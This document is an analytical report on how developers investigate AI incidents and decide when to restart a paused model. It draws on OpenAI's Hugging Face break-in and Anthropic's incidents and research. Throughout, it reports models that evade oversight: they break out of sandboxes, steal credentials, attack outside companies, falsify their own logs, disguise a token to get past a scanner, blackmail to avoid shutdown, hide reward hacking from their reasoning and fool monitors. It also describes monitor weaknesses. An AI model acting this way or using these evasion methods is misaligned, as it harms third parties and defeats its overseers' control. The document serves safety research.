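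In the invented case of the deleted backups, the log would record the full disk, the lock on the folder and the deletion. The circumstances were the broad access token and the phrase "old copies". The disposition, if it exists, is a habit of removing obstacles, and its training origin might be rewards for finished tasks. Knowing the circumstances or the disposition helps set the scope of a pause. The training origin matters most for the next model, which may be trained the same way.

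| Method | Level it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing logs | Events | Gaps and tampering in the records |
| Rerunning the model with one circumstance changed | Circumstances, and disposition if repeated across many situations | Needs a working copy of the model and a realistic copy of the situation |
| Inspecting the model's internal activity | Disposition | The output is hard to interpret and seldom identifies a cause |
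| Searching past training runs | Training origin, as a correlation | Shows what increased during training, not what made it increase |
| Attributing behaviour to training data | Training origin, as an estimate | Often picks out related material instead of the material responsible |
| Retraining with material added or removed | Training origin, by experiment | Expensive, and the result may not carry over to another model |

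### What happened and what set it off

An agent usually leaves a detailed log of its commands, their results and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). Anthropic relied heavily on the chain of thought when investigating break-ins by its own models, but warns that models do not always put into words everything that affects their actions.

Investigators can also cut the log off partway through, insert a question and see how the model answers, but the answer depends on how they ask. In Anthropic's tests, one model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. A model's account of its own reasons is evidence, but investigators need to check it against something other than the model's own statements.

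One way to check a suspected cause is to rerun the model with one detail changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly described a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs a dollar or two.

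That is about as clear as causal evidence about a model gets, but it covers only the circumstances of the error. The experiment shows that the names trigger the error and doesn't explain why the model relies on them over arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured results as reliable, because their investigating agent's written explanations of those results are often likely to be partly wrong or to omit an important cause.

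Incidents involving agents are harder to rerun than a single question, because they can last for days and involve outside systems that have since changed. Anthropic edited the logs of its incidents, restarted the models from the edited point and had another model simulate the outside world's responses. One model attacked far less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so the lack of information about authorization was a circumstance that mattered. Another model mostly carried on when new details made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. That result points towards a disposition, because changing the circumstances made so little difference.

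These reruns have a weakness that the coding example lacks. The edited log still contains everything the model did before the edit, so a model that has already misbehaved may just be continuing its earlier behaviour. A simulated internet may also be unconvincing in ways that affect the result.

### Whether the model has a disposition

A disposition shows up as a pattern, so the obvious way to find one is to run the model in many situations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

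One of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations that used ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for some of the easier models, but hardly helped with harder ones and sometimes made the results worse.

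An investigator who arrives after an incident has an advantage over the one in AuditBench, because they already know one behaviour to look for. The AuditBench investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working within a tight limit, so a stronger one might do better. The low scores are more worrying when the aim is to check, before a restart, whether the model has other bad tendencies that the incident did not reveal.

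Another approach is to look inside the model. Its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and researchers have built tools that translate them into words or labelled features. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of these tools. They gave a second model the transcript of a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve the second model's predictions for either of the two models they studied.

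The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read the model's internal activity. Researchers can also change that activity and observe the effect, which is a stronger causal test, but this study did not include it.

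Anthropic used similar tools on its incidents and got only weak evidence that one model's statements might not match its internal state. One of the tools can describe things that are not there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open challenge to make such tools give investigating agents an exceptional advantage. For now, internal inspection can support what investigators have found about a model's disposition by other means, but a regulator should be wary of an explanation based on inspection alone.

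### How training produced it

If investigators are confident that a model tends to work around obstacles, they can start looking for the cause in the records of past training runs. These show when the behaviour first appeared, whether it became more common and whether the model was rewarded for it. This is often the only affordable method for a frontier model, but it finds correlations, which don't establish the cause. For example, a model usually becomes more capable during training, so it may attempt more workarounds simply because it can now carry them out.

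A more ambitious method tries to identify the particular training examples responsible. The exact way to test an example is to retrain the model without it, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, but nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of examples. The usual shortcut is a formula called an influence function:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

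Here z is a training example, z′ is an example of the behaviour in question, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L lists how the error would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. If the gradients for the two examples point in similar directions, learning from z also pushed the model towards z′. The matrix H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for that curvature. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so every practical version approximates it.

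In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three approximations against real retraining. They trained small language models on a collection of text, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full text learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were responsible, and a good method should rank them at the top.

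For the easiest pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while ordinary keyword search, which involves no analysis of the model, got a perfect score. For facts, the best results were 35% with one collection of text and 26% with another. Many of the misses were still related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But a developer who tried to remove the source of a behaviour by deleting only the highest-ranked examples could easily leave most of that source in place.

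Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose patterns that probably depend on particular sentences. A habit of working around obstacles would be harder to trace, because a model could learn it from thousands of different tasks during reinforcement learning. Tracing may also be no easier in larger models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate on larger networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting the data.

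A developer that wants a convenient answer could exploit this unreliability. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports a preferred claim, even after other methods had contradicted it. A rule that accepted such evidence would at least need to specify the method before anyone saw the results.

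The remaining method is to retrain the model with material added or removed, which is a true experiment. Even this can give an unclear answer. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a set of facts, the models' accuracy on those facts fell by less than four percentage points. The drop was small partly because they used a multiple-choice test, where removing one fact can make another easier to guess, but models can also infer a fact from related material that remains. For a frontier model, each experiment could mean repeating weeks or months of training.

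### How investigators looked for the causes of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in happened during internal testing and did not involve OpenAI's customer products. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox and had to retrieve a secret string by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

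#### What OpenAI found

OpenAI reconstructed the events almost minute by minute, then looked for the circumstances that led to them. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI concluded that the difficult tasks were a significant reason why agents began probing their sandboxes.

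The association is strong, but it does not quite isolate the cause. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. An agent with an unsolvable task keeps working while others finish, so it has both more time to find the board and more reason to want help. OpenAI could separate these two explanations by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same amount of time.

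OpenAI did test another circumstance. Its customer products use detailed instructions and a harness that discourage harmful actions, while the agents in ExploitGym had much lighter instructions. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and harness from Codex, its coding product, could cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. This is good evidence that the setting mattered a great deal. It is less clear how far the result applies to the research model, because OpenAI does not say which model it tested and the experiment changed the instructions and the harness together.

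To find how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got the original through a flaw in the setup and copied it, and training rewarded the result. In another, an agent gave itself full control of its environment to finish a task that it could not do with its tools. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs used to make the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same during that run, but the rate of more serious ones increased sharply.

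This is more than a correlation, since the records show that the model was rewarded for the same behaviour that later caused the trouble. But OpenAI searched for that behaviour after the incident, and the published graph of probing covers only part of one training run. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the faulty tasks to see whether the probing disappears.

OpenAI's overall explanation is a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. This is plausible, but "rare" is harder to accept for the parts that OpenAI traced to training, because OpenAI also says that reward hacking is present in all current frontier language models.

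#### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI also invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in late July and August. OpenAI had planned a two-day stay but extended it after METR pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

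Their terms set out seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour, and METR answered that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and an agent given an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat.

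It was a fair question, and OpenAI's own figures support the answer. But the terms of METR's review left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could therefore confirm a cause in the test but not one in the training. OpenAI did publish its evidence about training, but METR did not see the report before publication, and checking the report's claims was also outside the scope of its review.

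The most serious obstacle was that METR could not run the research model. By then OpenAI had stopped all use and training of it and encrypted its weights, and it said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution, since the model had just helped attack another company, but it meant that METR had to work from the records. METR could not test whether the behaviour stopped when the same model was given a solvable task or when the message board was removed.

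METR estimates that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were all small trials and easy to spot, but it notes that more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

The three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look better than it was. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts were being deliberately deceptive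 but could not rule it out.

METR's investigation still changed the explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored. They had already worked out answers that would have passed. In their reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer they had obtained by cheating. On this account, this mistake helped turn ordinary cheating into an attack on another company. The two investigations had much the same records but differed about what the agents were trying to achieve, so a published motive should not count as settled just because it is plausible.

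METR wants later investigations to go further by letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents, including an initial period of eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents.

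### Anthropic's 80 exploitable environments

OpenAI's records suggest that rewarding a model for cheating in training can make it willing to break into computers. Anthropic tested this idea by training a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 real reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks together with the software that scores them. In each environment, models had cheated during earlier training or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

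*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to cheat in training and then went much further in simulated security tests. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, it attacked Hugging Face after confirming that the site appeared to be real. Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorized attack, and none of the released Claude models that Anthropic put through the simulations behaved as badly.

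The model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy. One member of the team says it is very hard to tell from normal alignment tests that anything is wrong with the model. This matters for any rule about restarting, because a developer could run many ordinary safety tests without detecting a disposition that appears only when a score is at stake.

The experiment shows that training on exploitable environments can be enough to produce this kind of behaviour in one model, but not that such training caused the Hugging Face break-in or any other incident. Anthropic trained its model on a high concentration of faulty environments, whereas a normal training run mixes them with many sound ones. When Anthropic reviewed its own production environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for various problems. OpenAI's research model also had a different design and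 history, and a simulation modelled on an incident cannot recreate everything that led to it.

The comparison with the earlier version of the model also leaves some doubt about the cause. The later version had learned to cheat, but it had also had more reinforcement learning. A better test would be to train a third copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. If that copy behaved well, the cheating would be the likely reason for the difference.

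Other experiments have had mixed results. In an earlier Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat became misaligned more generally. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute followed this up outside Anthropic's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and found only some of that effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a setup in which cheating did not lead to severe misbehaviour. Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour seems to depend on details of training that researchers have not yet identified.

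Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor" in the recent incidents, and Anthropic says it does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause of its own or other companies' incidents. The experiment could not support a much stronger claim. The evidence is still a good reason to repair faulty environments now, just as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without proving what caused a particular illness.

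### Is there a root cause to find?

Some accident researchers would call the search for a root cause misguided. Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in medicine and other complex work, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a serious accident in a well-defended system needs several faults at once, each harmless by itself. He thought it was therefore a mistake to call one of them the root cause, and that people do so more because they want to assign blame than because of how the system failed.

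Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a related objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Investigators can always trace the chain of events leading to an accident further back, and they tend to stop when they reach something familiar or that they know how to fix. Leveson would rather ask which controls should have kept the system within safe limits, and why they failed. The answer usually involves management and design decisions as well as the part that broke.

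The Hugging Face break-in fits this description well. The exercises included impossible tasks. The agents could leave messages in a shared software store, which had flaws its maker did not know about. Hugging Face users had left working credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI was not running its current monitoring, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If any one of these had been different, the attack might well have failed or never begun. Even a correct description of the scoring might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but only because they could then have cheated successfully without going there.

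But some contributing causes are much more worth removing than others, because they could contribute to many different incidents or because the model cannot easily find a substitute for them. Fixing one flaw in the software store does little if the agents can find another, as they did after an earlier repair. Removing a disposition to cheat would do more, because that disposition could contribute to incidents wherever the model is used.

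Impossible tasks look especially worth removing, because they helped set off the probing during the test and also appeared in training. OpenAI's records show that when agents in training could not complete a task as intended, they sometimes earned rewards for getting around the obstacle. Anthropic has independently found that environments where a model can cheat, or has to cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Neither company needs to prove that impossible tasks are the root cause to justify removing them.

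Cook and Leveson are right that a rule should not demand a single root cause. A developer can always produce one by stopping the inquiry at a convenient place. A better rule would require the main contributing causes, with evidence for each and some account of which other incidents they could lead to.

### What a rule could mean by "explained"

If a model had to stay offline until the training origin of its incident was found, some models would stay offline permanently, however safe they had become. Anthropic searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of one model's biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. Meeting a rule that required only the sequence of events would take little more than a careful reading of the logs.

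A reasonable standard would lie between these. The developer would reconstruct the events and disclose any gaps in the records. It would identify the circumstances that triggered the behaviour and show, by rerunning the model, that the behaviour becomes less common without them. It would then test the model in situations unlike the incident, including some in which it is scored, to see how far the disposition extends, and check whether related models share it. It would have to search its records for the behaviour's origin in training and report what it found, but it would not have to prove a cause.

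The rule could also judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict what the model will do when the situation changes, a standard Karvonen and colleagues use in their research. After an incident, an outside evaluator could choose new situations, and the developer would have to commit to its predictions before anyone ran the model. If the developer blames an ambiguous instruction but the model keeps deleting locked files when the instruction is clear, the explanation has failed. A convenient story would be much less likely to pass this test than to satisfy a requirement for a written report.

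Finding the cause would take weeks rather than days, judging by the eight weeks that Anthropic and METR have initially set aside. The developer would also have to keep a working copy of the model in a confined setting where outsiders could test it. OpenAI has explained the events of the Hugging Face break-in and many of the circumstances, and it has published evidence about the model's disposition and its origin in training. Nobody can test that evidence on the research model itself while it stays locked away.

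## Can a fix be shown to work when the cause is unknown?

Under a resume-after-fix rule, a developer has to show that its fix works, even if nobody knows why the model misbehaved. Testing can show that a known failure has become less common in the situations tested. It is much worse at showing that a rare failure is gone, or that the model won't misbehave in a related way in other situations.

Whether a fix can be shown to work when the cause is unknown depends largely on the kind of fix. A developer can correct the model, usually by training it further so that it no longer tends to misbehave. The developer can also contain the model with barriers that limit the harm whatever the model tries to do, such as a closed network connection, a narrower access token or a monitor that stops a session. In the invented case of the deleted backups, the confirmation step is containment, while training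 the agent to respect locks would be correction.

### What a developer can offer as evidence

The most direct evidence comes from a replay, in which the developer recreates the situation that went wrong, adds the fix and sees what happens. A replay can easily show that a fix fails, but it tests the fix only in the original situation.

Anthropic did something similar when it put newer models into the logs of its own break-ins, just before the harmful steps. In the log where Claude Mythos 5 had committed itself to uploading a malicious software package, the newer Claude Opus 5 held back every time. In the log where an internal research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. Anthropic sampled only the next step, and Opus 5 was continuing another model's work, so neither result is much evidence of how Opus 5 would behave from a fresh start. But a developer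 that had only the first incident to replay would have had no warning of how Opus 5 behaved in the second.

New tests of related situations are meant to catch failures that repeating the original test would miss. In 2025 researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, that retesting for blackmail alone would have missed.

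Deciding which situations are related is difficult, but a theory of the cause helps. In the invented case, testers who suspect the AI has a habit of removing obstacles would test it with other obstacles, while testers who suspect it misread "old copies" would test it with other ambiguous phrases. Without a theory, they have to test a wide range of situations.

A developer can also ask testers to break the fix, preferably testers who know how it works. This matters most for barriers, since a persistent model may also try to get past them. Anthropic checked whether the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its coding product, would have stopped the incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack closely resembled an ordinary security exercise. When Anthropic let Mythos 5 continue after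 a block, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the classifier would have kept blocking Mythos 5, but ran too few trials to know how often the model would have got through.

The last kind of evidence is a limited return, in which the developer restarts the activity for a small group, watches closely and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This tests the fix on real work, but it also puts people at risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully dealt with it. The danger depends on the worst thing the model could do in a single session. A limited return is reasonable for a coding agent working on copies of files, but reckless for a model that might attack a hospital.

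### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the developer in the invented case replays the job 300 times and the agent never deletes a protected file. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance:

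$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If customers start 10,000 such jobs a day, the test result is compatible with losing 100 sets of backups a day. The true number may well be zero, but the test doesn't show that it is.

Serious incidents can be far rarer than this. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of security tests in which its models could have reached the internet, and found that six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved attacks on real organizations. Anthropic would need about 70,500 clean runs to show that a fixed model fails less often than that, since 3/n would have to be smaller than 1/23,500. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 705,000.

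| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of this result if the fix did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 96% |
| 23,500 | 1 in 7,800 | 37% |
| 70,500 | 1 in 23,500 | 5% |
| 705,000 | 1 in 235,000 | Practically none |

A useless fix would still produce a thousand clean runs 96% of the time. A single failure in n runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so Anthropic would then need roughly 111,500 runs to show any improvement.

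The assumption that the runs are independent is also doubtful. Four of the six bad runs were repeats of the same test, and the AI attacked the same company in all four. If Anthropic counted them as one incident, the old rate would be three in 141,006, and Anthropic would need another 141,000 clean runs to show that a fix had lowered it. Replaying one job 300 times has the same weakness.

The runs also have to be long enough. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 published its malicious package about three quarters of the way through its actions. An hour-long test would probably have shown no problem. At ten hours each, 70,500 runs would take about 80 years of running time, although a developer can do many at once.

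Showing that a fix works also depends on noticing the failures. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident and a seventh bad run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which is far lower than one in 23,500 only because the wider search included a vast number of runs in which the model had no opportunity or no reason to attack anyone.

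Anthropic built a simulated security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. A developer can lower this rate by adding harmless runs, so a test for ending a pause should specify the conditions as well as the rate.

Knowing the conditions that trigger a failure greatly reduces the testing needed to show that a fix works. If a model fails 82% of the time in a particular kind of exercise, about 35 clean runs of that exercise are enough to show a tenfold improvement, compared with 705,000 runs in general testing. This is a strong practical reason to investigate before restarting, and investigators need only find what triggers the behaviour, not its origin in training. However, those 35 runs provide no reassurance about triggers that nobody has found.

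### Why a test may not resemble real use

The 3/n rule applies to real use only if the test runs resemble it. They may not, partly because people test for the problems they have thought of. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real, so more runs of the old tests would not have helped.

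A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and another newer model, Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Perhaps they would have stopped if real people had been at risk, in which case the test overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated while it was attacking real systems. The test can also overstate the danger because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour. It can understate the danger if a model behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching.

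A fix may also stop working with further training. Anthropic used AI agents to find fixes for ten alignment failures but did not check whether the gains survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer that keeps training a corrected model therefore has to keep testing it.

More runs don't reduce any of these problems. Running a simulation 700,000 times makes the estimate more precise without making the simulation more realistic. Returning the system to a small group of users avoids much of the problem, but they would take a long time to build up 70,500 sessions.

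### The return of OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a restart based on this kind of evidence. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Customers had never had access to the model, but a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI then paused internal use.

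In one episode, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another episode, the model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions when a scanner blocked it for using an access token. It split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, saying openly that this was to get past the scanner.

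OpenAI's fix aimed both to correct the model's behavior and to contain it. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It turned the observed failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of evaluating each action separately, and can pause the session and alert the user. Finally, it gave users better tools for seeing what the model had done.

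OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying "a small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is useful evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. Even 30 replays without a failure would have left a 10% failure rate plausible, and these replays did include failures. OpenAI also warns that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misaligned action again, partly because of randomness and partly because the company could not recreate the original environments perfectly. Replays in which the model attempted no misaligned action don't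 show whether the safeguards would have stopped one.

A resumption test should judge "low severity" by what an action could have done as well as what it did. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out first. In another, it logged in to other live machines under its user's account for no good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. The harm was small both times.

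The weeks of real use are better evidence than the replay in one respect, because the model was doing its intended work. OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in use, a link such tests need if they are to count as evidence of safety. But it gives no figures for this and no count of sessions since the restart. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often. It says this has not weakened them, but the replay tested an earlier version of the safeguards.

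Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but objected to the restart. Mowshowitz argues that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get round restrictions and do little about its motivation to try, so they will work only until a more capable model finds a way past them. Mowshowitz also doubts that forgetfulness was the real fault. The token episode supports that doubt, because the model explained how it was getting past a scanner and so had not forgotten the scanner was there. Better memory may have helped with other failures, but for the token episode OpenAI was relying on containment.

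That can be enough for limited internal use, provided the containment is present wherever the model runs. The day after OpenAI published its account, it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing without the company's current monitoring. The account does not mention the break-in or link the long-running model to it. Still, containment works only where it is in place, unlike a real correction to the model, which applies wherever the model runs.

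### Fixes that treat the symptom

Corrections have a different weakness, because training can remove the behaviour a test measures without removing the underlying disposition. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

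Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, misbehaviour fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much training data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the test score made the problem look closer to solved than it was. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

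The same thing happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had received some of this training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A different remedy, training Sonnet 4 to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, worked better. It matched the best score on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data and also improved the results of a separate audit. The advice was very unlike the test, where the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act, so the model can't simply have learned to recognise the test.

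The team did not need to know the cause to show that a remedy worked, though a rough explanation helped it choose better remedies. It had considered three explanations: that its alignment training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, that the rest of the training had, or that the alignment training had left a gap. The third fitted best, because nearly all of the alignment training had consisted of ordinary conversations with no tools for the model to use, and the model behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. But the evidence that a remedy worked came from the separate audit, and it would have been just as good if somebody had found the advice data by luck.

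In a small training run at Google, a penalty seems to have taught a model not to mention its reward hacking. The run, described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), was not part of any production model, and the penalty had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

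If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer that judged the model by reading its reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

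A developer can correct a behaviour without knowing its cause. Anthropic never traced Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a root cause, but it built 12 scenarios to provoke such reasoning and ran each model through them five times. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while the newer Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. This improvement is more convincing than most because Anthropic had not been tracking the behaviour closely before the incidents, so it had little chance to train its models to look good on the measure. However, a few of the newer models' runs still scored badly, and serious incidents are more likely to come from those runs than from the average one.

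### Which fixes need a causal account?

For the simplest kinds of containment, a developer has to know how harm could get out, but not why the model might cause it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which would hold whatever made the models attack. Boeing's 787 returned to service on similar reasoning, with a steel enclosure around its batteries, though nobody had established why they had overheated. Engineers can also check directly that a connection is closed, which is much easier than collecting 70,500 clean runs.

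Monitors are harder to trust because they have to recognise misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews activity after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident. The model's reasoning described the internet as simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic could find and test this weakness only because it had studied how the model misread its situation. So developers may need to understand a model's disposition to build a reliable monitor, though not how training produced that disposition.

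A barrier also has to leave the activity usable. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber requests would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth, almost immediately after processing the instructions. But they would also block many legitimate security tests, so the company does not use them for that work. A barrier that works against one model may also fail against the next. OpenAI's sandbox contained models that gave up quickly, but not one that would spend an hour looking for a way out.

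Corrections need the most support, because the developer is making a claim about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Testers can use a well-supported explanation of the incident to decide where else to look. Without one, the corrected model should at least have to pass tests that were not used in training and that someone other than the developer chose, including some very unlike the original incident. Until it does, it is safer to treat the correction as unproven and allow the model back only where the barriers would be enough by themselves.

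## What happened when developers restarted after a fix?

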